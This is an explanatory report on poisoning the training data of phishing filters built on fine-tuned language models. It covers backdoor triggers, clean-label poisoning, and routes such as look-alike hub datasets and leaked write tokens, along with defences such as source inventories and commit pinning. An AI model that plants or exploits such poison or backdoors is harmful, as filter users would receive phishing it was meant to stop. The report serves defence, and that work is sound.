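# Data poisoning through open dataset hubs and user-generated text, and what it does to phishing filters

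## What data poisoning is and how a phishing filter learns from text

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data so that the model misbehaves in a way that suits the attacker. Adding or altering training examples can be enough, without touching the model itself, because the model learns its rules from those examples. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces the first known case to 2006, when researchers misled a program that wrote signatures for computer worms. Poisoning attacks on spam filters followed in 2008. The catalogue also reports that around 2016, attackers sent Gmail millions of emails in several attempts to train its spam filter to let later malicious mail through.

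A phishing filter is a text classifier that labels each message as phishing or legitimate. A phishing message poses as one from a trusted sender to obtain passwords or money. The people who build these filters seldom write the training messages themselves. They download datasets from hubs such as Hugging Face and Kaggle, where anyone with an account can publish, and gather messages that colleagues have reported or the public has posted, so strangers influence what the filter learns.

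### How the filter learns

Training starts from pairs, each made of a message and its label. The classifier is a function with a large number of adjustable values, its parameters. For each message it returns a probability for each label, and the label with the higher probability becomes the output. A loss function then turns the error on each message into a number. One common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label in the file. If the label is "phishing" and the model gave phishing a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; if it gave only 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. Training looks for the parameters that make the total as small as possible:

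minimise over θ: Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, xᵢ for a message, yᵢ for its label, f_θ(xᵢ) for the model's probabilities and L for the loss. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) uses this formulation for image classifiers, and it applies unchanged to text. The label yᵢ is whatever the file contains, whether or not it is correct. If somebody has marked a phishing message as legitimate, the model lowers its loss by classifying that message as legitimate.

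Developers hold back some labelled messages from training and test the filter on them to see whether it has learned anything general. *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection* (2026), which gives an idea of the usual scale, merged six public email collections into 82,255 emails, 51.9% of them phishing, and used 65,804 for training and 16,451 for testing.

A held-out test set reliably measures how a filter handles new emails only if it is independent of the training set, and a random split does not guarantee that, even when no attacker is involved. *CyberCane* (2026) audited one phishing benchmark and found that, for 2,211 of its 2,300 test emails, the training set contained a rewrite of the same original. A detector that looks up similar known phishing caught 99.7% of the phishing among those emails. Its rate among the other 89 was much lower, at 82.1%, though that figure is rough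 because the sample is so small. *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* (2026) reports a more severe case, also without an attacker, in which an early version of an email classifier scored well on messages from the same sources as its training data but failed badly on real phishing it had not seen.

Most teams start with a language model that another organisation has pretrained on a vast body of unlabelled text, from which the model learns general patterns of language. They then fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on their own labelled messages. Fine-tuning needs little computing power. *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (2025) fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small open language model with about 66 million parameters, on one graphics processor in three to six passes through the data. The data came from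 a ready-made phishing set that the paper identifies by its uploader's account name, zefang-liu.

A filter can also work without fine-tuning. *JEV vs. LLMs* (2026) ran 1,500 emails from Kaggle through four systems as their providers supplied them, without further training. Poison in those emails could have distorted the scores but could not have changed the systems. This does not rule out poison in the providers' own training data, which customers can rarely inspect.

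### An invented filter

Suppose a company fine-tunes a phishing filter on 50,000 labelled messages, 25,000 phishing and 25,000 legitimate. The company and the numbers are invented.

| Source of the training messages | Messages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A dataset from a hub | 40,000 | 80% |
| Reports from the company's own staff | 6,000 | 12% |
| Social media posts | 4,000 | 8% |
| Total | 50,000 | 100% |

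All 50,000 messages are training examples, and the test messages are additional. The company's filter uses a language model that another party pretrained on text that includes Wikipedia, and none of that text appears in the table. Counting suspicious messages among the 50,000 would therefore miss any problem introduced during pretraining.

### What an attacker may want

The crudest aim of poisoning is to make the filter too inaccurate to use, which is called an availability attack. An attacker might, for instance, fill phishing examples with the vocabulary of ordinary office mail, so that the retrained filter quarantines invoices and meeting invitations until the company switches it off. The spam-filter attack of 2008 worked similarly, using long runs of words that also occur in legitimate email. Vassilev and colleagues note that routine monitoring usually exposes such attacks because they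 sharply lower standard performance figures.

Targeted poisoning changes the output only for inputs the attacker has chosen. Someone who plans to impersonate the company's payroll provider could plant messages in that provider's style that ask for bank details and are labelled legitimate. The filter would then pass the fake payroll notices while catching other phishing as before.

A backdoor is a learned rule that produces the attacker's chosen output whenever a trigger (a word, phrase or pattern) is present and leaves other outputs normal. Manoj and Blum (2021) illustrate this with a spam filter in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. The attacker takes typical spam, adds a small mark, labels it "not spam" and gets it into the training set. The model learns to associate the mark with that label. With a similar backdoor in a phishing filter, a fake password reset and a fake delivery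 notice could both get through if each carried the mark.

Training produces such a rule because the rule reduces the loss. Thousands of ordinary phishing messages move the parameters towards the output "phishing", while the marked ones, with their false labels, move them the other way. A model that uses the mark can fit both groups and so reach a lower total loss than a model that ignores it. In effect, it learns a second classifier on top of the first. Manoj and Blum prove that this can happen in simplified classifiers with spare capacity, meaning room to memorise patterns that never occur in ordinary data.

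A backdoor attack takes more work than other poisoning, because the attacker has to put the trigger into both the training data and the message that the filter later receives. Vassilev and colleagues call backdoors the only attacks in the literature that need control of both. Controlling the message is no extra work for a phisher, who writes it anyway.

Authors use the term "poisoning" differently. A backdoor changes the output for chosen inputs, so it is a form of targeted poisoning with a trigger, but Vassilev and colleagues list backdoors and targeted poisoning separately. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, reserve "poisoning" for attacks that reduce accuracy and treat backdoors as a separate category. A claim that a defence "stops poisoning" may therefore cover much less than a reader assumes.

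The planted payroll notices and the marked spam both have false labels, which a careful reader could notice. In clean-label poisoning, every poisoned example has a label that looks correct. This suits an attacker who can supply text but can't choose its label, for example when the company's own staff label incoming messages. Such attacks typically need more poisoned examples, according to Vassilev and colleagues, but they are more realistic because they assume less about the attacker's access.

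### Evasion and honest mistakes

In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the training data unchanged and alters the message until the finished filter lets it through, for example by misspelling a telltale word or moving the text into an image. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing webpages that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 evasion attempts among them. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked and blurred images, and had used no sophisticated optimisation.

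One way to tell evasion from poisoning is to check how a filter trained on clean data would handle the same message. If it would also pass the message, the attacker evaded the filter. If only the filter trained on the suspect data passes it, poisoning is the more likely explanation. The distinction affects the repair, because deleting training examples does little against evasion, and teaching the filter to recognize spelling tricks can leave a backdoor in place.

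Labels can also be wrong without an attacker. For *Trustworthiness Calibration Framework for Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025), two annotators labelled each email in a newly collected set and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.91. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement. On an evenly balanced set, 0.91 means the annotators disagreed on about 4.5% of emails. They settled these disagreements by discussion. At the same rate, the invented company would have about 2,250 disputable messages among its 50,000, too many for most teams to discuss individually.

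Honest errors can also lean in one direction. *JEV vs. LLMs* counted the label values "1", "true", "yes" and "phishing" as phishing and every other value as legitimate. Under that kind of rule, a phishing email with a blank or misspelt label counts as legitimate. Nothing suggests that this happened in the 1,500 emails, but the result would look much like labels flipped by an attacker. The number of wrong labels is therefore weak evidence of intent. Errors that share a phrase, an uploader or a payroll provider are stronger evidence, though a careless import can leave a pattern too.

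### Integrity, provenance and quality

Before the company trains on the hub dataset, it should ask whether the file is the one the publisher released, where the contents came from, and whether the messages and labels are correct. People often take an answer to one of these questions for an answer to all three, and the term "data integrity" adds to the confusion because it has more than one meaning. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in several countries, adopts a definition of the term that includes trust based on provenance. For data in transit, the same definition has the narrower sense that nobody has changed the data unexpectedly.

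Only the narrow sense can be checked mechanically. A cryptographic hash is a short string that a program computes from a file, and changing a single character of the file changes the string. If the publisher posts the hash and the company computes the same one after downloading, the file was not altered on the way. A file poisoned before the publisher computed the hash would also pass this check.

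Provenance is the record of who made the data, when and from what, and how it has changed since. It is most useful after something has gone wrong, when the company needs to find every message that came through a particular account. A full record can still describe bad data, and NSA repeats a warning that provenance metadata alone cannot establish whether content is true. According to the guidance, third-party data may also be inaccurate, by accident or by malice, and the damage can pass from a model trained on it to models that others build on that one. The invented filter is exposed to this because it is built on a borrowed language model.

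Judging a dataset's quality requires reading its messages. The hybrid pipeline's developers left some annotated collections out of their training set after profiling showed that the texts were synthetic templates and did not represent real phishing campaigns. A hash check would not have revealed this. Conversely, a copy whose hash does not match may contain good messages, for instance if somebody repaired the character encoding without documenting the change. The company would be right to reject that copy until it knew the reason, but the mismatch would not prove that the copy was poisoned.

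### The measures

The poison rate is the number of poisoned examples divided by the total number of training examples. If 250 of the company's 50,000 messages are poisoned, the rate is 0.5%. Guo and colleagues also compute the rate within each class, which can be quite different. If all 250 are labeled "legitimate", they make up 1% of the 25,000 messages with that label. The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs depends on the attack and the model, so it can't be determined from a percentage alone.

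Four further measures describe the trained filter:

- Clean accuracy = correctly labelled test messages ÷ all test messages, on ordinary test data that contains no trigger.
- False-negative rate = phishing messages labelled legitimate ÷ all phishing messages.
- False-positive rate = legitimate messages labelled phishing ÷ all legitimate messages.
- Attack success rate = the attacker's test inputs that receive the output the attacker wanted ÷ all the attacker's test inputs.

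The inputs used to test a backdoor should leave out messages that already belong to the class the attacker wants, as Guo and colleagues specify. For a phishing filter, the test should use only phishing messages with the trigger added. Legitimate mail would pass even without the backdoor, so including it would inflate the attack's measured success rate.

In another made-up example, the filter is tested on 1,000 phishing and 1,000 legitimate messages. It misses 30 of the phishing messages and wrongly stops 10 of the legitimate ones, so its false-negative rate is 3%, its false-positive rate is 1% and its clean accuracy is 1,960 out of 2,000, or 98%. The trigger is then added to 200 other phishing messages. If the filter passes 180 of them, the attack success rate is 90%, while the first three figures stay the same. Guo and colleagues say that a successful backdoor must leave the model performing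 about as well on clean test data as an unpoisoned one. The 90% should be compared with the share of the same 200 messages that a filter trained on clean data would pass. If that filter also passed most of them, the messages were simply hard to catch.

A test set drawn from the poisoned pool can also mislead because it will probably contain a few marked phishing messages falsely labeled "legitimate". The test then counts the backdoored filter as correct when it passes these messages and a sound filter as wrong when it flags them.

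## Listing the sources of training text and who can change each

Before a team collects any training text, it can list the sources it plans to use and who could change each one. Making this list later is harder because by then someone has merged the messages into one file, which may no longer show where each came from.

Software makers keep a comparable list, called a software bill of materials. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a nested inventory of a product's "ingredients" and reports the views of 12 people from six US government agencies on it. The participants said that tools still produce different lists for the same software, and that a list typically covers one component but not the components it depends on. They also wanted a way to state "known unknowns". A list of training sources can fail in the same ways, so it needs a row for each dataset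 inside a dataset and should allow "unknown" as an answer.

The datasheet, a form for documenting datasets that Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2021, records who created a dataset and for what purpose, what errors it contains and how its makers distribute it. According to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), the form already covers part of what a security reviewer needs, and a few more specific questions would cover the rest. For poisoning, the useful additions are questions about whether an outsider can alter the text, the label, the moment of collection or the code that loads the data. An outsider here means anyone whose actions the team does not control, including the person who uploaded the dataset.

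### What an outsider could alter

An attacker who controls the text but not the label is limited to clean-label poisoning, unless the labellers make a mistake, so it matters who assigned the labels and how. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that the properties of a labelled dataset depend on the version of the labelling scheme, the pool of annotators and the rules for settling disagreements, so the inventory should include all three.

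When a team copies an outside source matters because the source can change without notice. A platform may alter its search results, or an uploader may replace a file under the same name. Cesarano and Monperrus warn that such changes enter the dataset unnoticed unless the team records the state of the source when copying it. If an outsider can influence or predict when the team will copy the source, a planted change has to go unnoticed only until then, when it might otherwise have to go unnoticed for months.

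The code that loads a dataset is easy to overlook because it isn't data. A script that unpacks a dataset or converts its labels can change the examples after everyone has checked them, either on purpose or through a careless import rule. Code from an outsider can also run other commands on the team's machine. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) examines this risk for shared models. It reports six previously unknown flaws in tools that advertised security features, each of which let a model file run an attacker's code. Most of the frameworks and hubs studied addressed the risk only partly, often by leaving the responsibility to users. The study did not cover datasets, but it is relevant here because the invented company also downloads a pretrained model.

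The company's inventory might look like this:

| Source | Text | Label | Moment of collection | Loading code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub dataset (40,000 messages) | Yes: the uploader, and whoever wrote or collected the original emails | Yes: the uploader, or whoever labelled the originals | Partly: the company picks the day, but the uploader can replace the file before then | Yes, if the company runs a script that comes with the dataset |
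| Staff reports (6,000) | Yes: anyone who can email the staff | Indirectly: a sender can influence what employees report | Partly: the sender decides when a message arrives, the company when to export it | No, if the company wrote the export script |
| Social media posts (4,000) | Yes: anyone with an account | Yes, if votes, hashtags or user reports supply the label; no, if the company's annotators do | Partly: users can add, edit or delete posts before collection | Partly: the company writes the script, but the platform decides what its interface returns |
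| Pretrained language model (none of the 50,000) | Yes: among others, anyone who can edit Wikipedia | Does not apply: the text has no labels | Unknown: the model's developer chose the dates | Yes, if the model file can contain code |

Outsiders wrote, or could have written, almost all the text in the table, so the number of messages a single outsider could change is a better way to rank the sources than a "yes" in the text column. The hub uploader could change all 40,000, along with their labels. A phisher who wants to influence the staff reports has to get messages into employees' inboxes and then depends on what the employees do with them. If the company's own annotators label the social media posts, a user of the platform can add text but can't choose its label.

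The first row may also combine several sources. MIT News reported in 2024 that some of the original licence information is often lost when crowdsourced platforms combine datasets into larger collections. The name of the person who labelled the messages could be lost in the same way. The company should therefore try to split the 40,000 messages into one row for each original collection and enter "unknown" where it cannot trace the source. Each row also needs the date of the copy, an identifier for the source and the layout of its fields. Cesarano and Monperrus list these among the records that later let a team reconstruct what it trained on.

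### What practitioners reported in 2023

The survey by Grosse and colleagues gives some idea of how many organisations are open to outsiders in these ways. From 21 April to 6 July 2023, 271 people who work with AI in industry answered an anonymous questionnaire, each about a single project. Outsiders could not access the training data, according to 71.6% of participants, while 6.6% said it was publicly accessible. The rest skipped the question or gave another answer.

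These answers concern the finished training set, and much of the text in a closed set can still come from public places. Among the participants with inaccessible data, 47.1% used no public data. Another 42.2% drew at least 1% of their data from public sources, and 10% drew more than 75%. The invented company would fall into this last group because 88% of the messages in its training file come from the hub and social media, even though the file sits on an internal server.

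Secure storage does not fix data that someone altered at its public source. Suppose an uploader adds 250 fake payroll notices labelled "legitimate" to the hub dataset. A company then downloads the dataset, encrypts it and lets only two employees open it, but the 250 notices are already in its copy. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says that access controls and encryption address many risks to AI data but not poisoned training data, which calls for filtering. Restricting access is still worthwhile because it keeps intruders from adding poison after the download.

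Poisoning can also enter through third-party models. In the survey, 48.1% of participants said they fine-tuned such models, and only 24.3% said they used none.

The survey has several weaknesses as a guide to text classifiers. It covered AI of all kinds, and Grosse and colleagues do not report separate results for text. Only 201 of the 271 participants answered every question, and 20.7% did not answer the question about the share of public data. Participants could answer it with an educated guess. The sample leans towards Europe and North America, and the answers are more than three years old.

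The survey also had no question about what checks public data goes through before training, though these may affect the risk of poisoning as much as the data's source does. Participants did rate how easily they could judge the quality of their training data, on a scale from 0 to 100, but the researchers left these answers out of the analysis because they were scattered around the middle and carried too little information.

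### Whether attackers have the access that research assumes

Grosse and colleagues used their results to criticise the research on poisoning. Using a review by Cinà and colleagues, they noted how much of the training data each attack altered. In 13 of 16 poisoning papers, the attacks altered 10–30% of the data, and in the other three they altered more. In 20 of 32 papers on backdoors, the attacks altered 10–30%, and in the other 12 they altered less than 10%.

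At most 10.7% of survey participants drew between 10% and 30% of their data from public sources, while 30.3% used no public data and 20.4% drew less than 10% from it. The 10.7% figure is partly an estimate because the answer options jumped from "10%–15%" to "25%–50%". Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume attackers have more access than is realistic, and recommend more work on attacks that alter less than 10% of the data. The review concentrated on image classifiers, so its counts may not describe research on text.

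The comparison uses the share of public data as the share an attacker could alter, but the two can differ widely. A team that draws 80% of its data from public sources falls outside the 10–30% range, yet a single uploader might be able to poison 20% of its examples. Another team might draw 20% of its data from thousands of unrelated authors, none of whom could alter more than a tiny part.

For the invented filter, a poison rate of 10% means 5,000 messages. The hub uploader could reach it by altering one in eight of the hub's messages. An attacker using staff reports and social media would have to supply half of everything the company collects from those two sources. A rate of 30% means 15,000 messages, which is more than the two sources contribute together. The rates in the criticised papers are therefore plausible for a malicious uploader but far-fetched for someone who can only send emails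 or write posts.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which closes a US government research programme on hidden backdoors, puts more weight on the danger. It calls the poisoning of web-scale datasets "theoretically feasible and increasingly practical" and argues that organisations must account for adversarial content in any large dataset. In support, it cites a 2023 conference talk about attackers who take over one fragment of a large, scattered dataset and put their own content there. Such a demonstration shows that an outsider can insert content, but not how often this happens or how much of the data one outsider could change.

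Both views can be right, since a large dataset may be easy to add text to but hard to alter by 10%. Grosse and colleagues themselves accept that poisoning and backdoors are possible in practice, and they estimate that an attack altering 5% of the training data could apply to 40.6% of cases. An attack that needed to alter less of the data would apply to more cases. The criticism is therefore weaker against attacks that need only a few hundred poisoned examples than against those that need thousands.

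There is less evidence about actual attacks. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners and found that some had experienced poisoning or evasion. Ordinary security problems, such as weak access control and botnets, appeared to worry them more. Such a survey probably undercounts poisoning, because a team whose filter has a working backdoor may have no reason to suspect one.

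### How text teams choose and check datasets

A search found no surveys or interviews from 2025 or 2026 on how people who build text classifiers check their datasets for poisoning. The closest work deals with fairness, data quality or reusing other people's models.

In late 2023, Cunningham, Shao and colleagues questioned 47 people in the United States who work with language data, though their subject was fair representation (*Advancing Data Equity*, 2025). About 77% had collected or annotated training data, but only 32% had developed ways to evaluate how well it works. In a later discussion with five practitioners, a language engineer who had spent about two years as an annotator said that deadlines had made speed count for much more than quality.

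Some teams use existing datasets without revising them. This is one of two approaches described in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), which is based on interviews with people who make or study datasets for red teaming, the practice of provoking a model into harmful output in order to test it. *A Survey on Open Dataset Search in the LLM Era* (2025) concludes that dataset search tools mainly help people find relevant data and give less weight to quality, provenance and trust. A search for "phishing emails" may therefore rank a well-matched dataset of unknown origin above a well-documented one.

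Those who do check have no common method. *Understanding the Dataset Practitioners Behind Large Language Model Development* (Qian, Reif and Kahng, 2024) reports interviews with ten people at Google who work on datasets. They considered data quality a top priority but did not agree on how to define or measure it, and they relied on intuition or wrote their own code. A small team with one hub dataset and far fewer resources than Google is unlikely to have a better procedure. It can also be unclear who is responsible for checking. In *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation* (2022), a study of people who work on text generation, 71% of survey participants saw a frequent need to evaluate training datasets, but the study found that formal evaluation rarely happens, and one interviewee wondered who was supposed to validate them all.

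*S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026) summarises a September 2025 industry meeting whose participants said that organisations also find it hard to pick third-party pretrained models they can trust. For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 developers who reuse such models and surveyed 86 practitioners. Most were well aware that models can fail, through leaked data or biased output for instance, but they often failed to address this adequately when preparing a project and selecting a model. The developers blamed a lack of concrete guidance, among other things, and poor documentation made the work harder.

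Training in security may make people more alert to the problem. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) found that professionals with a security background were more concerned about attacks on machine learning. It found no such link for a machine learning background, but with only 12 participants it could easily have missed one. Greater concern may not change where people get their data. In the 2023 survey, knowledge of security had no significant correlation with the share of public training data. Participants with more AI experience used somewhat less public data, but the correlation was weak (−0.23).

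## Taking a dataset from an open hub

The invented company can download its largest source, the hub dataset of 40,000 messages, with one line of code. Someone at the company will probably look at the dataset's description, account name and download count first, but the uploader wrote the description, chose the name and can inflate the count. Hugging Face scans for malware and leaked passwords, but none of its documented checks tests whether a label is correct.

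### From the search page to the local copy

In mid-November 2026, Hugging Face listed 1,130,423 datasets. Visitors can filter the list by language, licence or task, but the uploader supplies this information. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Cards*, each dataset's card is a text file in its repository, the folder that holds the dataset's files and their history. Settings at the top of the card give the language, licence and other tags, which the hub displays. The hub automatically detects whether the files contain text, images or sound, but the uploader can override the result with a tag.

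A link to a research paper can also make a dataset seem more credible. If the dataset's card includes one, the hub adds the paper's identifier to the dataset's tags, and clicking the tag leads to the paper. Hugging Face doesn't describe any check that the uploader wrote the paper or that the rows match those in the paper. So a stranger's altered copy could carry the same tag as the original.

The dataset's rows are better evidence of its contents than its card is. Hugging Face's Data Studio viewer displays them in the browser, so the company can read some messages and their labels before downloading anything. Reading a sample would expose a dataset full of nonsense but could easily miss a small amount of poison. If 250 of the 40,000 messages were poisoned, a random sample of 50 would contain none of them about 73% of the time.

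A dataset's full name on the hub consists of the account name and the dataset name. An organisation that has verified its internet domain can display a "verified" badge, which Hugging Face's *Advanced Security* lists among the features of the Team & Enterprise plans. The badge is good evidence that the account belongs to whoever controls the domain, but it isn't evidence about any particular dataset. A missing badge means little, because a university group or an individual researcher may not have such a plan.

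The names in a dataset's change history are less reliable. Each change is a commit, which records the state of the files, a time and an author. According to Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG*, Git, the software that keeps this history, controls who may upload changes but does not authenticate the named author, so someone with permission to upload could enter another person's name. Authors can sign their commits with a private cryptographic key, and the hub marks a commit as verified if the signature matches a public key on the account. Signing is optional, so an unsigned commit isn't suspicious in itself, but the company should ask why if a publisher who has always signed stops.

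A high download count suggests that people or programs use a dataset, but the users may never have read it. According to Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats*, the hub counts all files that one internet address downloads within five minutes as a single download. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* says that later downloads by the same user are counted separately. A script that fetches the dataset once an hour would therefore add 720 downloads in 30 days, whether it belonged to an attacker or to a team that downloads a fresh copy for every test. Counts from before September 2024 are not comparable with later ones, because until then the hub counted only calls from Hugging Face's own Python library.

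### Pinning a revision

Most teams that work in Python can load a hub dataset by passing its name to the `load_dataset` function. The function also accepts a revision, which, according to Hugging Face's *Load*, can be a branch, a tag or a commit hash. A branch such as "main" points to the latest commit in a line of changes, so it moves with every update. A tag such as "v1.0" normally stays on one commit, but someone with enough access can move it to another. Git computes a commit hash from the commit's contents.

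Only a commit hash ensures that a download always contains the same files, because an attacker could reuse the name of a branch or tag to deliver other files. Bandit, a program that searches Python code for security flaws, therefore has a rule, *B615*, that warns when a download specifies no revision, or only "main" or a version tag.

Suppose the company reviews the dataset on 1 March and retrains its filter on 15 March. In between, the uploader adds 250 fake payroll notices labelled "legitimate". If the training script downloads "main", it gets the notices too. The company can prevent this by pinning the download to the hash of the commit it reviewed, so that the script gets the 40,000 messages from 1 March. Pinning doesn't help if the notices were already there on 1 March, and it also keeps out any corrections the uploader has made since.

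Pinning a revision in one script does not pin it for a colleague who downloads the data another way. Hugging Face's *Downloading datasets* describes several alternatives, including a command-line program, a Git copy of the whole repository, and a method that makes the repository look like a local folder. The hub also offers storage buckets, which keep no version history and so have no commit to pin. For files from a bucket or an ordinary web address, the company has to keep its own copy and compute its own hash.

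After the first download, the library keeps a copy of the data in a cache on the company's computer and can load it from there without a connection. A proposed fix of 26 April 2026, recorded in Hugging Face's *github issues*, reports that when the hub is unreachable, `load_dataset` ignores the requested revision and returns the most recently modified version in the cache. Hugging Face has since released newer versions of the library, including *datasets 5.2.0* (2026) on 9 November. The company should test whether its version still has this fault.

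It should also hash the files that enter training and store that hash with the commit hash, because it can't rely on the hub to reconstruct later which files it used. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the download analytics that organisations receive show how much data each member downloaded but do not record which repositories, revisions or files.

### Code that runs when a dataset loads

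Some datasets on the hub came with a loading script, a Python program that generated the rows. An older version of Hugging Face's *Load a dataset from the Hub* told users to review these scripts and their authors, even though the company scanned all uploads for malware. Version 4.0.0 of its `datasets` library ended support for the scripts, but a team that keeps an older version to load an old dataset still risks running malicious code.

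The change can also lead people to unfamiliar copies. In *Cannot load Conll2003*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user could no longer load a dataset because its repository contained a script. Someone recommended a copy without a script, under a different account. That account appears in Hugging Face's own examples, and there is no reason to distrust the copy. But a newcomer following similar advice would have to check who made the copy and whether its rows matched the original.

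In July 2026, a malicious dataset ran code on one of Hugging Face's own servers, and the attacker then stole credentials and entered internal systems, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face closed the flaws and reported no evidence of tampering with public datasets. Such code can compromise the machine that processes a dataset, unlike poisoned text, which has no effect until someone trains a model on it.

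### Why a malware scan misses a false label

Hugging Face uses the antivirus program ClamAV to scan every file in a repository at each commit. According to its documentation page *Malware Scanning*, a file receives an "ok" or "infected" badge, and an unsafe file triggers a warning to users. A file with neither badge has not necessarily passed, because its scan may be pending or may have failed.

ClamAV looks for known malware signatures, according to Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights*. A signature is a pattern that identifies malicious software, such as a sequence of bytes from a known virus. Hugging Face also checks files in pickle, a Python storage format that can contain executable code. Cisco announced that it would scan every public file on the hub with an updated ClamAV engine. The security company JFrog also scans model files for malicious code, according to Hugging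 Face's *Third-party scanner*.

These scanners can't detect a false label. Suppose a row in the hub dataset holds a fake payroll notice labelled 1, for phishing, and an attacker changes the 1 to 0. The file still contains no program, and its format is still correct. The 0 isn't suspicious in itself, because it is the right label for every legitimate message in the file. To find the error, a scanner would have to recognise the notice as phishing, which is what the company is training its filter to do. In clean-label poisoning, the labels are correct, so even a perfect phishing detector would find no wrong ones.

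A phishing dataset could also set off a malware warning for an innocent reason, for example if its makers kept the harmful attachments from the original emails. The company should then leave the attachments unopened and find out what caused the warning, but this would not show whether the labels are correct.

The hub's secrets scan looks for passwords, access tokens and similar credentials left in files. According to Hugging Face's *Secrets Scanning*, the hub runs a program called TruffleHog at each upload and emails the uploader about any credential it has confirmed to work. Uploaders can switch these emails off. People who download the dataset probably won't be notified.

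### How poison can enter

The simplest route is to publish a look-alike dataset. *I'm worried about adversarial training data*, an essay on planted examples in fine-tuning data, raises the possibility that someone could download a popular dataset, insert a few rows and publish the result as a supposedly cleaner version. Its author had used the most popular dataset of its kind on Hugging Face and admitted to not having read all 50,000 examples. The attacker needs no access to the original account and can copy the dataset card along with the data. If the company can still obtain the original, it can compare the two versions row by row and read only the differences.

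The anonymous post *I poisoned a Hugging Face dataset and it stayed up for 6 months* (2026) describes someone doing this in practice, but the account is unverified. The dataset supposedly held 1,050 code samples, 50 of them poisoned, and reached 2,400 downloads before the post's author reported it. The same text appears under Vechron's name, and it is unclear where it was first published. The dataset is reportedly gone, so outsiders cannot inspect it. The post also makes at least two mistakes about the hub. It claims that `load_dataset` runs code by default, although the library no longer supports loading scripts, and its author could not find a way to view sample rows, although Data Studio shows them. The story may still be true, but it can't count as evidence of how long poisoned data survives on the hub.

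An attacker can also take over the account that publishes the genuine dataset. A write token is a string of characters that lets a program upload changes on the account's behalf. An attacker with a leaked write token could add poisoned rows to any dataset the token can modify, without needing the owner's password. The altered dataset would keep its name, card and download count, and the organisation's badge if it had one.

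Such tokens do leak. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports that Truffle Security searched every public dataset on the hub, 187 million files in all, and found 221,303 distinct credentials that still worked. They were in 6,003 datasets, equal to roughly 0.5% of the number listed in November. Most of the credentials opened other services, such as databases and cloud accounts, but 237 were Hugging Face tokens with write access and 70 were tokens with administrator rights over an organisation.

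The post is dated 1 June 2026 but mentions news about OpenAI and Hugging Face that became public only in July, so Truffle must have revised it later or misdated it. The company sells tools for finding leaked credentials, so it has a reason to report a large number, though it counted only credentials that it had tested. The tokens are evidence that outsiders could have changed some datasets, but not that anyone did.

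The hub's own use of TruffleHog did not keep these credentials out, probably in part because the uploader often isn't the person whose secret has leaked. Ayrey describes a working key for a Brazilian lending company's cloud account that someone had pasted into a chatbot conversation. The key ended up in a dataset of such conversations, which was then copied about 18 times. Poisoned rows could spread in the same way, and deleting them from the original would leave them in the copies.

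An attacker could also take over an abandoned account name. If a hub lets a new user register a name its owner has given up, old scripts that load data by that name could receive the new user's files. This depends on the hub's rules for deleted and renamed accounts, so the company should check those rules before relying on a dataset whose publisher has disappeared.

A malicious uploader can poison a dataset without breaking into anything, either from the start or after teams have begun using a sound version. An honest uploader may do similar damage by accident, for instance by importing a new batch with its labels reversed.

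A re-upload that merges several collections and drops their sources is a less obvious problem, because the uploader may mean no harm. Without the sources, the company may add the same messages twice. If it combines two hub datasets that contain the same 250 poisoned examples, it ends up with 500 unless it removes duplicates.

Pinning helps against some of these problems but not others:

| Way in | Effect of pinning a reviewed commit | Another way to notice |
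|---|---|---|
| Look-alike copy | None: the company pins the look-alike | Compare its rows with the original |
| Compromised account | Keeps out changes made after the review | Ask the publisher about unexplained or newly unsigned commits |
| Re-registered account name | The download fails, unless the new owner has restored the same commit with the same files | Compare the change history with an earlier copy |
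| Later change by the uploader | Keeps the change out | Compare the old and new commits |
| Re-upload without sources | None: the sources are already missing | Search older collections for the same messages |

The company should expect look-alikes and re-uploads on Kaggle too. It should not assume that Kaggle runs the same scans, counts downloads the same way or offers an equivalent of the commit hash. If the company cannot request a fixed version, it can save the files it reviewed and train only on that copy.

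### What audits of dataset documentation found

It is hard to measure how often re-uploaded datasets lose their sources, but licences offer a clue, because an auditor can compare the licence on a hub with the one the dataset's creators chose. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of machine learning and law researchers, traced more than 1,800 text datasets used to fine-tune language models back to their origins and recorded their creators, sources and licences. MIT News reported in 2024 that more than 70% of the datasets on popular hosting sites lacked some licence information, and about 50% had licence information with errors. The correct licences were often more restrictive than the ones on the hosting sites.

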